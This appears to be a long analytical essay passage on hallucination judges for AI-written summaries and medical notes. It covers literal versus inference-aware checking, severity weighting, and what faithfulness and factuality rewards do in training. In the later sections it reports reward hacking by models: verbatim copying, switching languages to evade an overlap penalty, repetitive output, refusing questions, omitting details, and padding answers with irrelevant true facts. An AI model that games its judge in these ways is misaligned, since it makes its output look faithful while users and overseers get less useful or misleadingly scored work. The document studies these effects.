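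The other five are inferences, but their quality varies. The plan to avoid penicillin follows from an allergy the patient reported, and the literal judge missed the connection because the allergy and the plan belong to different sections of the note. The diagnoses of an ulcer and acid reflux disease fit the symptoms and treatment, but the note presents them as settled. The five steps don't include a check on how firmly a note states an inference, so the inference-aware judge accepted an unhedged ulcer diagnosis even though the tier 3 example is hedged with "likely".

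The remaining two are harder to defend. The note describes the patient as "alert, in no acute distress". The inference-aware judge's rules allow that phrase if the vital signs are normal, but the transcript contains no vital signs, and the patient calls the pain "pretty bad". The note also suggests referral to a stomach specialist if symptoms persist. This is standard care, but the doctor never mentioned it.

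The rules conflict on this last kind of claim. They require the judge to flag any test or procedure that nobody mentioned. But the researchers also say the literal judge was wrong to flag some entries, for example an order for a blood-sugar test for a patient with classic diabetes symptoms. A judge following both instructions could reach either verdict.

### Doubts about the comparison

The inference-aware judge and the humans flagged nearly the same share of claims (9.1% and 10.4%), but they may not have flagged the same ones. The judge must have missed at least one in eight of the claims that the humans flagged, and it could have missed all of them, because the averages don't measure overlap.

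The human figure is uncertain too. The researchers thank one doctor for verifying the notes, but they do not report how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. The researchers attribute the remaining gap of 1.3 percentage points to normal variation between annotators, which they did not measure.

The inference-aware judge also differed from the literal one in both its prompt and its access to the knowledge base, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The researchers wrote the judge's rules to correct particular mistakes, and they report no test on new transcripts. The penicillin case, for instance, appears both in the description of the rules and among the judge's successes. The researchers also work for a company in the field, which has an interest in measures that make AI-written notes look safer.

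Besides the invented age and the "15 pack-years", the printed note also schedules a reassessment in "4-8 weeks" when the doctor said four. The age could have come from the patient's chart, which the doctor consults during the visit, but that would not explain the other two. None of the three appears in the list of verdicts. The list includes two fabrications that both judges caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither is in the printed note. The example therefore doesn't show whether the inference-aware judge would catch the errors that are in the note.

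These doubts affect the inference-aware judge more than the literal one. Even if the annotators had missed half of the real errors, making the true error rate about 21%, at least 40% of the literal judge's flags would still be false. The study is good evidence that a literal judge flags a lot of valid content, but much weaker evidence that the inference-aware judge is safe to use.

### The case for literal checking

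A medical note records both what happened and what is probably true. A patient may have an ulcer that nobody has named, but a referral exists only if the doctor makes one. If a note lists a referral the doctor never mentioned, the next clinician may assume a specialist is already handling the problem.

AI scribes, which write notes from consultations, do make this kind of error. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) covers scribes that the province had approved for purchase. According to a news account, *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, nine of the 20 vendors' systems hallucinated patient information in simple tests, and the auditors' examples include nonexistent referrals for blood tests or therapy. Omissions were more common, with 17 of the 20 systems missing key details about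 mental health.

Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit tested scribes from 2024 and that serious deployments assume a clinician will review each note. Review makes hallucinations less dangerous, but it probably helps less with omissions, because a busy doctor can more easily delete a doubtful line than notice that a useful one is missing.

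Regulation gives developers another reason to prefer a literal judge. Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices, the TGA, treats software as a medical device if it adds diagnostic or treatment suggestions, but not if it only summarises what a practitioner has already stated. GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* reports that a scribe counts as a device if it generates a diagnosis that the practitioner did not explicitly state. A scribe that wrote "peptic ulcer disease" for the stomach patient would seem to qualify. The regulator's review, as quoted in RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, found that users often see scribes propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician gave. A company that wanted to stay outside the device rules could reasonably choose a literal judge, even if its notes were somewhat worse.

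Unsupported diagnoses can also spread from patient records into summaries. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took the records of 300 hospital admissions and had one model rewrite a passage in each. They then made a second version of the passage that added a diagnosis missing from the record, worded as an unresolved possibility. Another model read each version and summarised the hospital stay. The edit caused the added diagnosis to appear in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does, a difference that was not statistically significant. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

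The summaries almost always kept the hedge on the added diagnoses, but these diagnoses could still do harm. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The sample is small, but it shows that hedging does not make every inference harmless. A lenient judge might also miss such errors, because it might accept a diagnosis that often accompanies the patient's condition as a reasonable inference.

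These arguments support strictness more for some claims than for others. Examination findings, orders, doses and referrals report events, so only evidence that those events took place can support them. Diagnoses and explanations interpret the evidence, so the evidence can support them even if nobody said them aloud. The plan to avoid penicillin falls between the two, because it is a treatment decision the doctor never voiced but also an important safety precaution. Writing "Penicillin allergy: avoid amoxicillin if treating H. pylori" gives the same warning without attributing a decision to the doctor.

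### How other audits treat inference

Other audits have not repeated the two-judge comparison, but they show how much a hallucination rate depends on how an audit scores inferences. Their percentages cannot simply be averaged because, according to *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, scores are comparable only when their definitions, units and metrics are compatible. *Beyond human ears* mentions studies of AI scribes with hallucination rates of about 1–3% and notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions.

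The problem has grown as models have improved. Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that most additions from outside the source were wrong. Two years later, *Hallucinated but Factual!* by Cao, Dong and Cheung reported that much of the content researchers had called hallucinated was true. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) compared summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B with summaries by BART, an older and smaller model. Two fact-checkers marked everything that lacked evidence in the conversation, and a linguist sorted the errors by type. Plausible conclusions without direct evidence, which the researchers call circumstantial inferences, made up about 38% of the errors in the newer models' summaries, compared with 1% in BART's.

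Not all of these inferences were valid. In one case, GPT-4 mentioned "their son" when two people were arguing about who would collect a child from kindergarten, which most readers would accept. In another, a summary called Peyton the daughter of a man named Cameron because he had addressed her as "Honey", although she could as easily be his wife. Ferracane and colleagues add that inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar has higher stakes than inferring a family tie. An unknown part of the 38% of errors was therefore flagged wrongly, and a better judge would need to examine all of them.

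How a metric treats valid additions can also change which model scores better. When Bao and colleagues counted only clearly unwanted hallucinations, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 64% of Phi-3-mini's contained at least one. When they also counted questionable and benign hallucinations, the rates rose to 84% for Claude and 79% for Phi-3-mini. A developer who used the broader count would have chosen Phi-3-mini, even though more of its summaries contained clearly unwanted hallucinations. The passages were deliberately difficult ones on which automatic detectors disagreed, so in ordinary use the rates would be lower and the reversal perhaps rarer.

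Most automatic judges did poorly on the same difficult summaries. The best detector in the original study had a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing would give 50%. In a follow-up, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84%. That is a large improvement, but accuracy alone does not show whether the remaining mistakes were on valid inferences.

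Medical researchers have adopted opposite rules. *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) describes a system that drafts a summary of a patient's record, checks each sentence and rewrites the ones it flags. The prompt tells the checker not to use inference, clinical knowledge or common sense, and to treat any statement that requires them as unsupported. The researchers chose this rule to stop the checker from accepting claims just because they sound plausible.

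In the paper's own example, the checker catches real errors but also flags a valid inference. The record describes a patient who was well until "10 days ago, when he began" having headaches, and the draft turns this into a "10-year-old male". The checker correctly flags the age, as well as two serious errors elsewhere in the draft, a claim that cancer has spread and a firm result for a test still in progress. But it also flags the patient's gender as unspecified, although the record refers to the patient as "he".

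In a survey, 23 people rated the revised summaries much better for hallucination. An LLM judge also scored the system's summaries of hospital records slightly higher for completeness than the plain model's (3.43 against 3.25 out of 5). So there is no sign that this literal checker made the summaries less complete overall. But the judge also had instructions to ignore plausible inference, so its completeness scores might not reflect a loss of valid inferences.

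*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) applies a looser rule to summaries that language models wrote about emergency-department patients. Its automatic checker flags conditions, drugs, measurements and procedures that do not match the patient's record. It does not check possible diagnoses, and it accepts common inferences such as anaemia from low haemoglobin or hypertension from raised blood pressure. It still flagged at least one fact as unsupported in about 24.2% of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.7% of those by Qwen3-8B.

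Some hallucinations therefore remain even when inference is allowed. But more than 80% of each model's unsupported facts were medical conditions, the category in which a list of permitted inferences is most likely to be incomplete. The researchers did not have doctors check the flags, so some may be false. The list could also allow too much, since one high blood pressure reading in an emergency department does not establish that a patient has hypertension.

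### Counting errors by severity

Counting all claims equally would be a weakness even if every flag were correct. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter gives the example of a note that wrongly reports vomiting. The error could lead to the wrong treatment if the note says the patient vomited, but probably won't if it says the patient's wife did. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations overall can be the better choice if fewer of them do harm.

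Reiter also points out that a sentence can be literally true and still mislead. A basketball report said that one player led his team with 18 points and that another "added 15", but the second player was on the opposing team. A checker that looked up each number would pass the sentence. Literal checking can therefore miss harmful errors as well as flag harmless additions. Reiter leaves open how to treat inferences that are likely but not certain. A reader commented on the post that insulin dependence follows from type 1 diabetes but not from type 2, which shows why a general rule is hard to write.

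Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 orthodontics questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment, such as a description of a clinical protocol that does not exist. Most of the other answers with hallucinations had citations that the researchers could not verify.

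The choice of measure also changed how the models compared. Their overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% to 100%, but their rates of clinically important error ranged only from 10% to 16%. The overall ranking mostly reflected how the models cited sources. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, so Llama had far more chances to give an untraceable one.

The sevenfold gap depends on how Allaf and Ozcan defined a clinically important error, a definition they set themselves after their main analysis. Under six alternative definitions, the gap ranged from 2.1-fold to 7.9-fold. The questions were also a stress test, since 45 of them mentioned something invented, so the rates are little evidence of what happens in ordinary use.

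Most of this gap concerns severity and is unrelated to valid inference, but two of the findings involve false flags. An automatic rule flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers. When the two researchers examined them, they confirmed wrong values in nine (17%), found acceptable values that lacked a source in 36 and could not settle the other eight. Another 78 answers counted as hallucinated under the broader definition only because a request to a citation database had failed.

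Weighting each flag by the harm the error would cause helps when the flags are correct, but with a literal judge it can make the suppression of valid inferences worse. Suppose an incorrect diagnosis has a weight of 5 and an incorrect detail of smoking history has a weight of 1. If the judge flags 80% of valid inferred diagnoses and 95% of invented smoking histories, the expected penalty is 4 for a valid diagnosis and 0.95 for an invented history. Without weights, the penalties would be 0.80 and 0.95, so only the weighted metric gives the valid diagnosis a higher penalty. Claims that would be most harmful if wrong are often the most useful if right, so the weights can discourage the most useful inferences. Developers should therefore measure false flags before they add severity weights.

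### A check before training

Before using a judge's score in training, a developer can measure how often the judge flags each type of claim. The claims should come from the model to be trained, and clinicians should sort them by type and confirm which are valid. The developer then plants known errors in some of the notes, because natural errors may be too rare to show what the judge misses. Clinicians should check the planted errors too, since in the hospital-records experiment the clinician found only 14 of 24 planted diagnoses to be unsupported.

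The table gives invented results for a literal judge and a lenient one.

| Type of claim | Number checked | Literal judge flags | Lenient judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: stated outright | 200 | 4 (2%) | 6 (3%) |
| Valid: reworded in medical terms | 100 | 30 (30%) | 9 (9%) |
| Valid: inferred | 100 | 80 (80%) | 35 (35%) |
| Planted: decision that nobody made | 50 | 48 (96%) | 10 (20%) |
| Planted: invented fact | 50 | 48 (96%) | 40 (80%) |
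| All claims | 500 | 210 (42%) | 100 (20%) |

The sample contains 100 errors in 500 claims, so the true error rate is 20%. The lenient judge's overall rate is also 20%, but half of its flags are false and it misses half of the errors. Comparing only the overall rates would not reveal these mistakes.

If every claim earns a reward of 1, the rates by type also predict the fixed penalty per flag at which training starts to favour dropping each type of claim. Under the lenient judge, this penalty is 1.25 for invented facts, about 2.9 for valid inferences and 5 for invented decisions. A penalty of 2 would therefore discourage invented facts and spare valid inferences, but any penalty high enough to discourage invented decisions would also discourage valid inferences. Under the literal judge, only a penalty between about 1.04 and 1.25 would discourage both kinds of error and spare valid inferences,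 much as in the 30-claim example, so the estimated rates would have to be very accurate.

With 50 planted facts, an observed catch rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 89%, and the range is wider if many of the claims come from the same few notes. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a model's own, so they should resemble its real mistakes, such as a slightly wrong follow-up date or a possible diagnosis stated as certain.

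The sensible repair would be to combine these two judges. The developer could apply the literal rule to orders, referrals and examination findings, and the lenient rule to diagnoses and explanations, then run the same check on the combined judge.

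## What faithfulness training does to summaries

A summariser can satisfy almost any faithfulness judge by copying, because a source supports its own sentences. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) uses a sentence about Joejoe, a capybara who lives in Las Vegas and has almost 60,000 Instagram followers. "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" is an extractive summary, made of words taken from the source. An abstractive summary puts the content in new words, such as "A Las Vegas rodent has become a minor internet celebrity". The source never calls Joejoe a rodent or a celebrity, so a literal judge might flag both words, but it would have no reason to flag the extractive summary.

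Copying can still introduce errors when a model joins fragments together. In another of their examples, an article reports that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return for a match, but the summary names Dean Marney and Reid instead. Copying whole sentences is much safer. The software company Vectara runs the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Vectara agrees in its FAQ that a summariser that only copied and pasted would get a perfect score.

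Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the incentive as a formula. They study answers that a model writes from retrieved passages, a task close to summarisation, and score each answer by the share of its sentences that the passages support:

score = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Here ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, s_c is the share of copied sentences that count as supported, and s_a is the same share for sentences the model wrote itself. In one set of model outputs, human annotators found 1.9% of copied sentences unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the others. A model with those rates would score 87.8% if it copied nothing and 98.1% if it copied everything, although copying would not make its own writing more accurate.

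### The trade-off between faithfulness and abstractiveness

Durmus and colleagues asked people to check summary sentences from several models, leaving out any copied whole from the article. A model called BERTSUM, trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, mostly copied, and annotators judged its remaining sentences faithful 95% of the time. For the same model trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with heavily reworded summaries, the figure was only 61%. But XSum is a poor test of rewording because its reference summaries are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts missing from the rest of the article. A model trained on them therefore learns to add unsupported facts.

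In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) compared different levels of copying within a single dataset. They measured what share of each reference summary's words appeared in its article, sorted the training examples into four groups by that share, and trained a copy of the language model BART on each group. They trained a fifth copy on all the examples as a baseline. Three annotators then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

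The four group models are the controls. Their results form a curve that shows how much faithfulness a summariser can gain just by copying more. A method that makes a real improvement should lie above it. The table gives the results for Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, with the curve's values estimated by drawing straight lines between neighbouring controls.

| Model | Words found in the article | Faithfulness | Curve at the same level of copying |
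|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control, second group | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control, third group | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control, most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation and DAE training were two recent methods for improving faithfulness. Loss truncation ignores the training examples on which the model has the highest loss, and DAE training uses only the words that a factuality detector accepts. Both beat the baseline by three or four points, but they also copied more and ended up slightly below the curve. On a second dataset, of how-to articles, DAE training beat the curve but loss truncation did not. Neither method, then, consistently did better than simple copying.

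Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes the four controls' summaries of an article and chooses the least extractive one that a trained checker accepts. The chosen summaries were slightly more faithful than the baseline's and copied much less. When the researchers used human judgements to choose among the four summaries instead, faithfulness reached 98% with about the same amount of copying. The models could already write faithful summaries in new words, but the selector often failed to choose them.

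Valid inferences wrongly flagged as errors probably don't explain the trade-off in this study, because the annotators accepted a summary if a reader could infer all its information from the article. The more abstractive summaries really did contain more errors. Some of those errors may have come from the training data, since reference summaries with many new words are the most likely to contain unsupported facts.

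Word overlap is also only a rough guide to inference. Replacing "vomiting" with "emesis" in a note introduces a new word but no inference, and a summary can include an inference using only words from the article. A rise in copying shows that a model rewords less, which may or may not mean that it infers less.

### Gains that copying does not explain

*Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mainly changed how a trained model chooses its words. Before choosing a word, the model drafts the rest of the summary, and a metric scores how closely the draft matches the article. The model then favours words that lead to high-scoring drafts. On 200 XSum articles, this raised the share of summaries that annotators rated free of factual errors from 43.5% to 56.5%. A measure of abstractiveness fell by 7.27%.

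Those two percentages use different scales, so they don't show that copying accounts for only a quarter of the gain. The informativeness ratings are better evidence. Annotators saw five summaries of each article and picked the most and least informative. The share of "most" votes minus the share of "least" votes was 1.8 points for the standard method and 17.7 for the new one, so the new method's summaries were more faithful without being less informative.

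Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, built a faithfulness judge into training. Their judge was a textual entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward combined its verdict with a penalty for moving away from the original summariser:

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability that the article entails the summary) − α × departure from the original model

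In an 11-billion-parameter model trained on XSum, the weaker penalty (α = 0.1) raised the share of summaries that the classifier accepted from 64% to 95%. Human raters judged 57% of the summaries fully supported, up from 27%, and said that 78% captured the article's main idea, up from 62%.

The summaries also became 18% shorter, and the share of their words found in the article rose from 69% to 75%. The average copied fragment was still only about one word long, so the model was mostly copying single words rather than sentences. With the stronger penalty (α = 0.2), length, copying and faithfulness all changed less. Even then, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries about half as long as the references.

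Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict on a summary changed during training. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or time, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth". In one case, the model first wrote that police had arrested two people on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and later wrote only that they had been arrested. Roit and colleagues do not report how many of the dropped details were correct.

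The human ratings don't settle this, because none of the questions penalised a missing detail. One asked whether the summary captured the main idea. Another asked whether it was concise, and raters were told to answer no if it included anything not central to the article.

The classifier that judged summaries in this experiment was more lenient than the human raters. The raters rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the model trained with the weaker penalty, 28 of them for small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. The classifier had accepted most of those 28. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador when the article did not mention his job. Roit and colleagues write that he did hold the post but that the model should not have added it. An overly literal classifier is therefore unlikely to explain the shorter summaries. Omission blindness is a better explanation, because the only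 penalty the model could incur for leaving out a doubtful detail was the one for moving away from its starting point.

### Penalties for copying

Copying was much more blatant in a recent commercial model. *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) describes INS-S1, a family of insurance models from the Chinese company Ant Group. The researchers based a reward on HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

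The reward went through four versions:

1. It penalised unsupported content, and the model began copying text from the prompt word for word.
2. It added a penalty for long runs of words that matched the prompt, and the model began mixing Chinese and English, which got around the overlap check.
3. It added a requirement to keep to one language, and the output fell into repetitive patterns.
4. It added a penalty for those patterns.

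The final 32-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B, the model it was built on. But HHEM provided both the reward and the test, so the improvement could partly reflect learning what HHEM accepts. Zhu and colleagues give no figures for the first three versions, so the extent of the copying is unknown. The later penalties also did nothing to encourage inference, since a close paraphrase of the source would pass both HHEM and the overlap check.

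Zhu and colleagues ran about 40 general benchmarks to test whether the model had lost other abilities. The scores they report alongside the hallucination rate barely changed. Both models scored 71.7% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 66.6 to 65.4. These tests would detect a serious loss of reasoning ability but not a habit of leaving inferences out of summaries, because a model can solve a mathematics problem when asked and still omit a likely diagnosis from a note. The researchers' own insurance benchmark would also miss this habit, because it scores open-ended answers for faithfulness.

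They also ran a blind comparison on real insurance queries, using the 235-billion-parameter version after further training. Its answers won or tied 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a similarly trained Qwen model whose answers were about as long. This is some evidence that the larger model's answers hadn't become empty, but replying to customers is a different task from summarising.

Vectara's leaderboard reports each model's answer rate and average summary length. According to a copy of the August 2025 table on Ecosyste.ms, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B ranked first with a hallucination rate of 0.6% and an average of 87 words per summary, while the runner-up, a Gemini model, averaged 65. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't require short summaries. But length doesn't indicate whether a model copied, since a summary may be long because it copies a lot.

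Pham and colleagues measured the effects of trying to block copying. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to increase the share of supported sentences in its answers, first without a safeguard against copying and then with one of two penalties. The table shows results on ASQA, a set of questions with known answers.

| Training | Copied words | Average length | Refusals | Match with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
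| None | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward alone | 72.8% | 14 words | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for moving from the original model | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Without a safeguard, the model copied more and wrote far less. The penalty for moving away from the original model stopped the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled. The penalty for copying led the model to decline most questions. Each safeguard blocked one easy way to raise the score and left others open, much as happened with the four versions of the insurance model.

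One solution was to reward individual sentences. A sentence gets credit only if the model did not copy it, the passages support it, and it adds information beyond the question. Across five datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's average number of supported, uncopied sentences per answer from 2.2 to 3.0 and lowered the average error rate of its uncopied sentences from 4.7% to 2.9%. Faithfulness training can therefore reduce copying if it rewards original sentences. But credit still depends on the checker, so a valid inference that the checker rejects gets no more credit than a fabrication.

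### Detector feedback in medical summaries

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) used feedback from hallucination detectors to train models to turn a hospital's record of a patient's stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. A detector marked suspect passages in a draft and the model revised them, and this repeated until the detector found nothing or the process reached a limit. Each original draft and its revision then formed a pair for direct preference optimisation, with the revision preferred.

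The researchers tried two detectors. One, MedCat, matches medical concepts in the summary against those in the record. The other is a language model with a prompt based on medical annotation guidelines. Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary marked the hallucinations and rated the quality. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Unsupported statements | Contradictions or false facts | Total | Relevance rating |
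|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revision with the prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| Preference training with MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

Preference training roughly halved the number of hallucinations. Ratings for consistency, coherence and relevance rose, and fluency stayed the same. Fine-tuning on clinician-written summaries nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, probably because clinicians draw on more than the hospital record, and a model that imitates them has to invent the extra facts.

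Preference training reduced unsupported statements from 21 to 7 but left contradictions at 8. A concept matcher could easily produce this pattern, because it can detect a diagnosis that is absent from the record but may miss a false statement about a diagnosis the record contains. However, the counts are small, and revision with the prompted detector reduced both kinds of error.

The instructions for revising a draft told the model not to infer new diagnoses, drugs, procedures or dates, and to prefer the record's exact terms, which encourages copying. They also told it to add any clinically important fact the draft had missed, which discourages omission. A model trained on these revisions could include more of what the record states but leave out diagnoses that the record only suggests. Because the ban on new diagnoses applied regardless of what the detector flagged, the experiment can't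 isolate the effect of false flags. The researchers list this among the method's limitations.

The paper reports no count of omissions. The relevance ratings make a large loss of important content unlikely, but they apply to whole summaries and could miss the loss of one useful inference. The hallucination counts would miss it too if the clinicians had accepted the inference as valid, because it would never have been counted and losing it would not change them.

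### Whether the lost content was valid

Pham and colleagues' experiment gives the clearest evidence that correct content disappeared, because ASQA has known answers. When training shortened the responses to 14 words, their match with those answers fell by 18 points. But the passages may have stated many of the answers outright, so the drop doesn't show that the lost content was inferred.

In the other training experiments, the same change could make a summary better or worse. If the article about the water park never mentioned manslaughter, removing the word from the summary corrected an error. If the article did mention it, the summary lost a relevant fact. If the article only described circumstances that implied manslaughter, the summary may have lost a valid inference. Length, word overlap and the judge's score would change in much the same way in each case.

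Researchers could tell these cases apart by sorting and judging the original model's claims, as in the pre-training check described earlier, and then checking which ones still appear in the trained model's summaries of the same sources. If valid inferences that the judge had flagged were dropped more often than similar ones it had accepted, false flags would be the likely cause. If both were dropped equally often, omission blindness would be more likely. Roit and colleagues already had summaries of the same articles from successive stages of training, so much of the remaining work would be labelling.

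## What factuality rewards do to long answers

A summary can only draw on its source. A question like "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" comes with no source, so the checker has to search for evidence and the model decides which facts to include. The model can improve its score by dropping risky facts, as summarisers do, and also by adding safe ones that nobody asked for.

Early experiments trained models on pairs of answers prepared in advance. Tian and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), ranked a model's own answers with FActScore, the biography metric, and then applied direct preference optimisation. Lin and colleagues' FLAME (2024) ranked answers in a similar way, but also changed the earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For factual questions, it used the model's own answers as examples, because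 imitating unfamiliar facts can teach a model to make things up. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), criticise both methods for favouring precision over recall, which makes models overly cautious.

FLAME's developers reported no loss of helpfulness, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce that result. When the team retrained the 70-billion-parameter version, an LLM judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained version 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The team had to replace some unreleased components and a retired judge, which may explain part of the gap. In a separate test on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, FLAME reduced the number of supported claims per biography from 12.0 to 10.6 without improving precision, which went from 35.1%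 to 33.8%.

### A reward with three terms

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, also started from Llama-3.1-8B but used reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. Its checker, VeriScore, works much like FActScore, except that it searches Google for evidence and ignores statements that can't be verified, such as opinions.

If VeriScore extracts T claims and finds support for F of them, the reward is:

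reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is nearly the same as precision. The extra 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each additional fact worth less than the last. With λ at 0.01, going from 20 supported claims to 40 adds less than 0.007 to the reward. The third term covers relevance and general quality. The original Llama model writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two answers is better. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 regardless of its content.

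Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each new question.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. One set consists of requests for biographies, and two contain questions chosen because models answer them badly. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

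| Training | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | | | 55.9% | 17.5 | not given | 51.0% |
| Precision term | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
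| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose the version rewarded for precision and relevance, but not detail, as their main model. It made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. In its answer about Bellevue, for example, the original model named the wrong founder and invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the hospital's street address.

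### Shorter answers and padded answers

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone teaches a model to write much shorter and less detailed answers, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty and both would have perfect precision. But in their table, the precision term alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The win rate, however, fell to 43.5%, and they suggest that some of the added facts were less relevant to the question.

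Both outcomes follow from the rule for rates, under which a score improves when a model deletes a claim that is riskier than average or adds one that is safer. Which of the two a model will do depends on the training method and the exact form of the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers favours short ones, partly because leaving out doubtful claims makes an answer both shorter and more precise. Short answers also have more extreme scores by chance. If every claim had a 45% chance of being supported, about one in 54 five-claim answers would be fully supported, but almost no forty-claim answer would. This preference for short answers probably explains much of the fall in supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5, although the example answers also came from a prompt that asked the model to reason first, which may have affected their length.

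Chen and colleagues knew about this bias and tried to remove it from another version, trained with direct preference optimisation, by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. This stopped the answers from shrinking, but they were still less useful. That version made 25.7 supported claims per answer, slightly more than the original model, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

In reinforcement learning, the extra 1 in the denominator matters because it makes this term rise with the number of claims at any fixed precision, as Amatya and colleagues point out. A single correct claim scores 1/2, whereas fifty correct claims score 50/51, or 0.98. Even a fifty-claim answer with only 26 correct claims scores slightly above 1/2. The one-fact shortcut therefore does not work under the reward used for the results in Chen and colleagues' table. Their warning about it may describe earlier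 experiments with plain precision, for which they give no figures.

The answers could also have become both shorter and more detailed. Under the precision term alone, total claims fell from about 46 to 40 because the number of unsupported claims fell by more than the number of supported claims increased.

An early version of the Meta model produced an extreme case of padding. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. If the answer had stopped after his profession, it would have scored 1/2. Adding twenty correct facts about the law would raise the score to 21/22, or about 0.95, without telling the reader anything more about Wildes.

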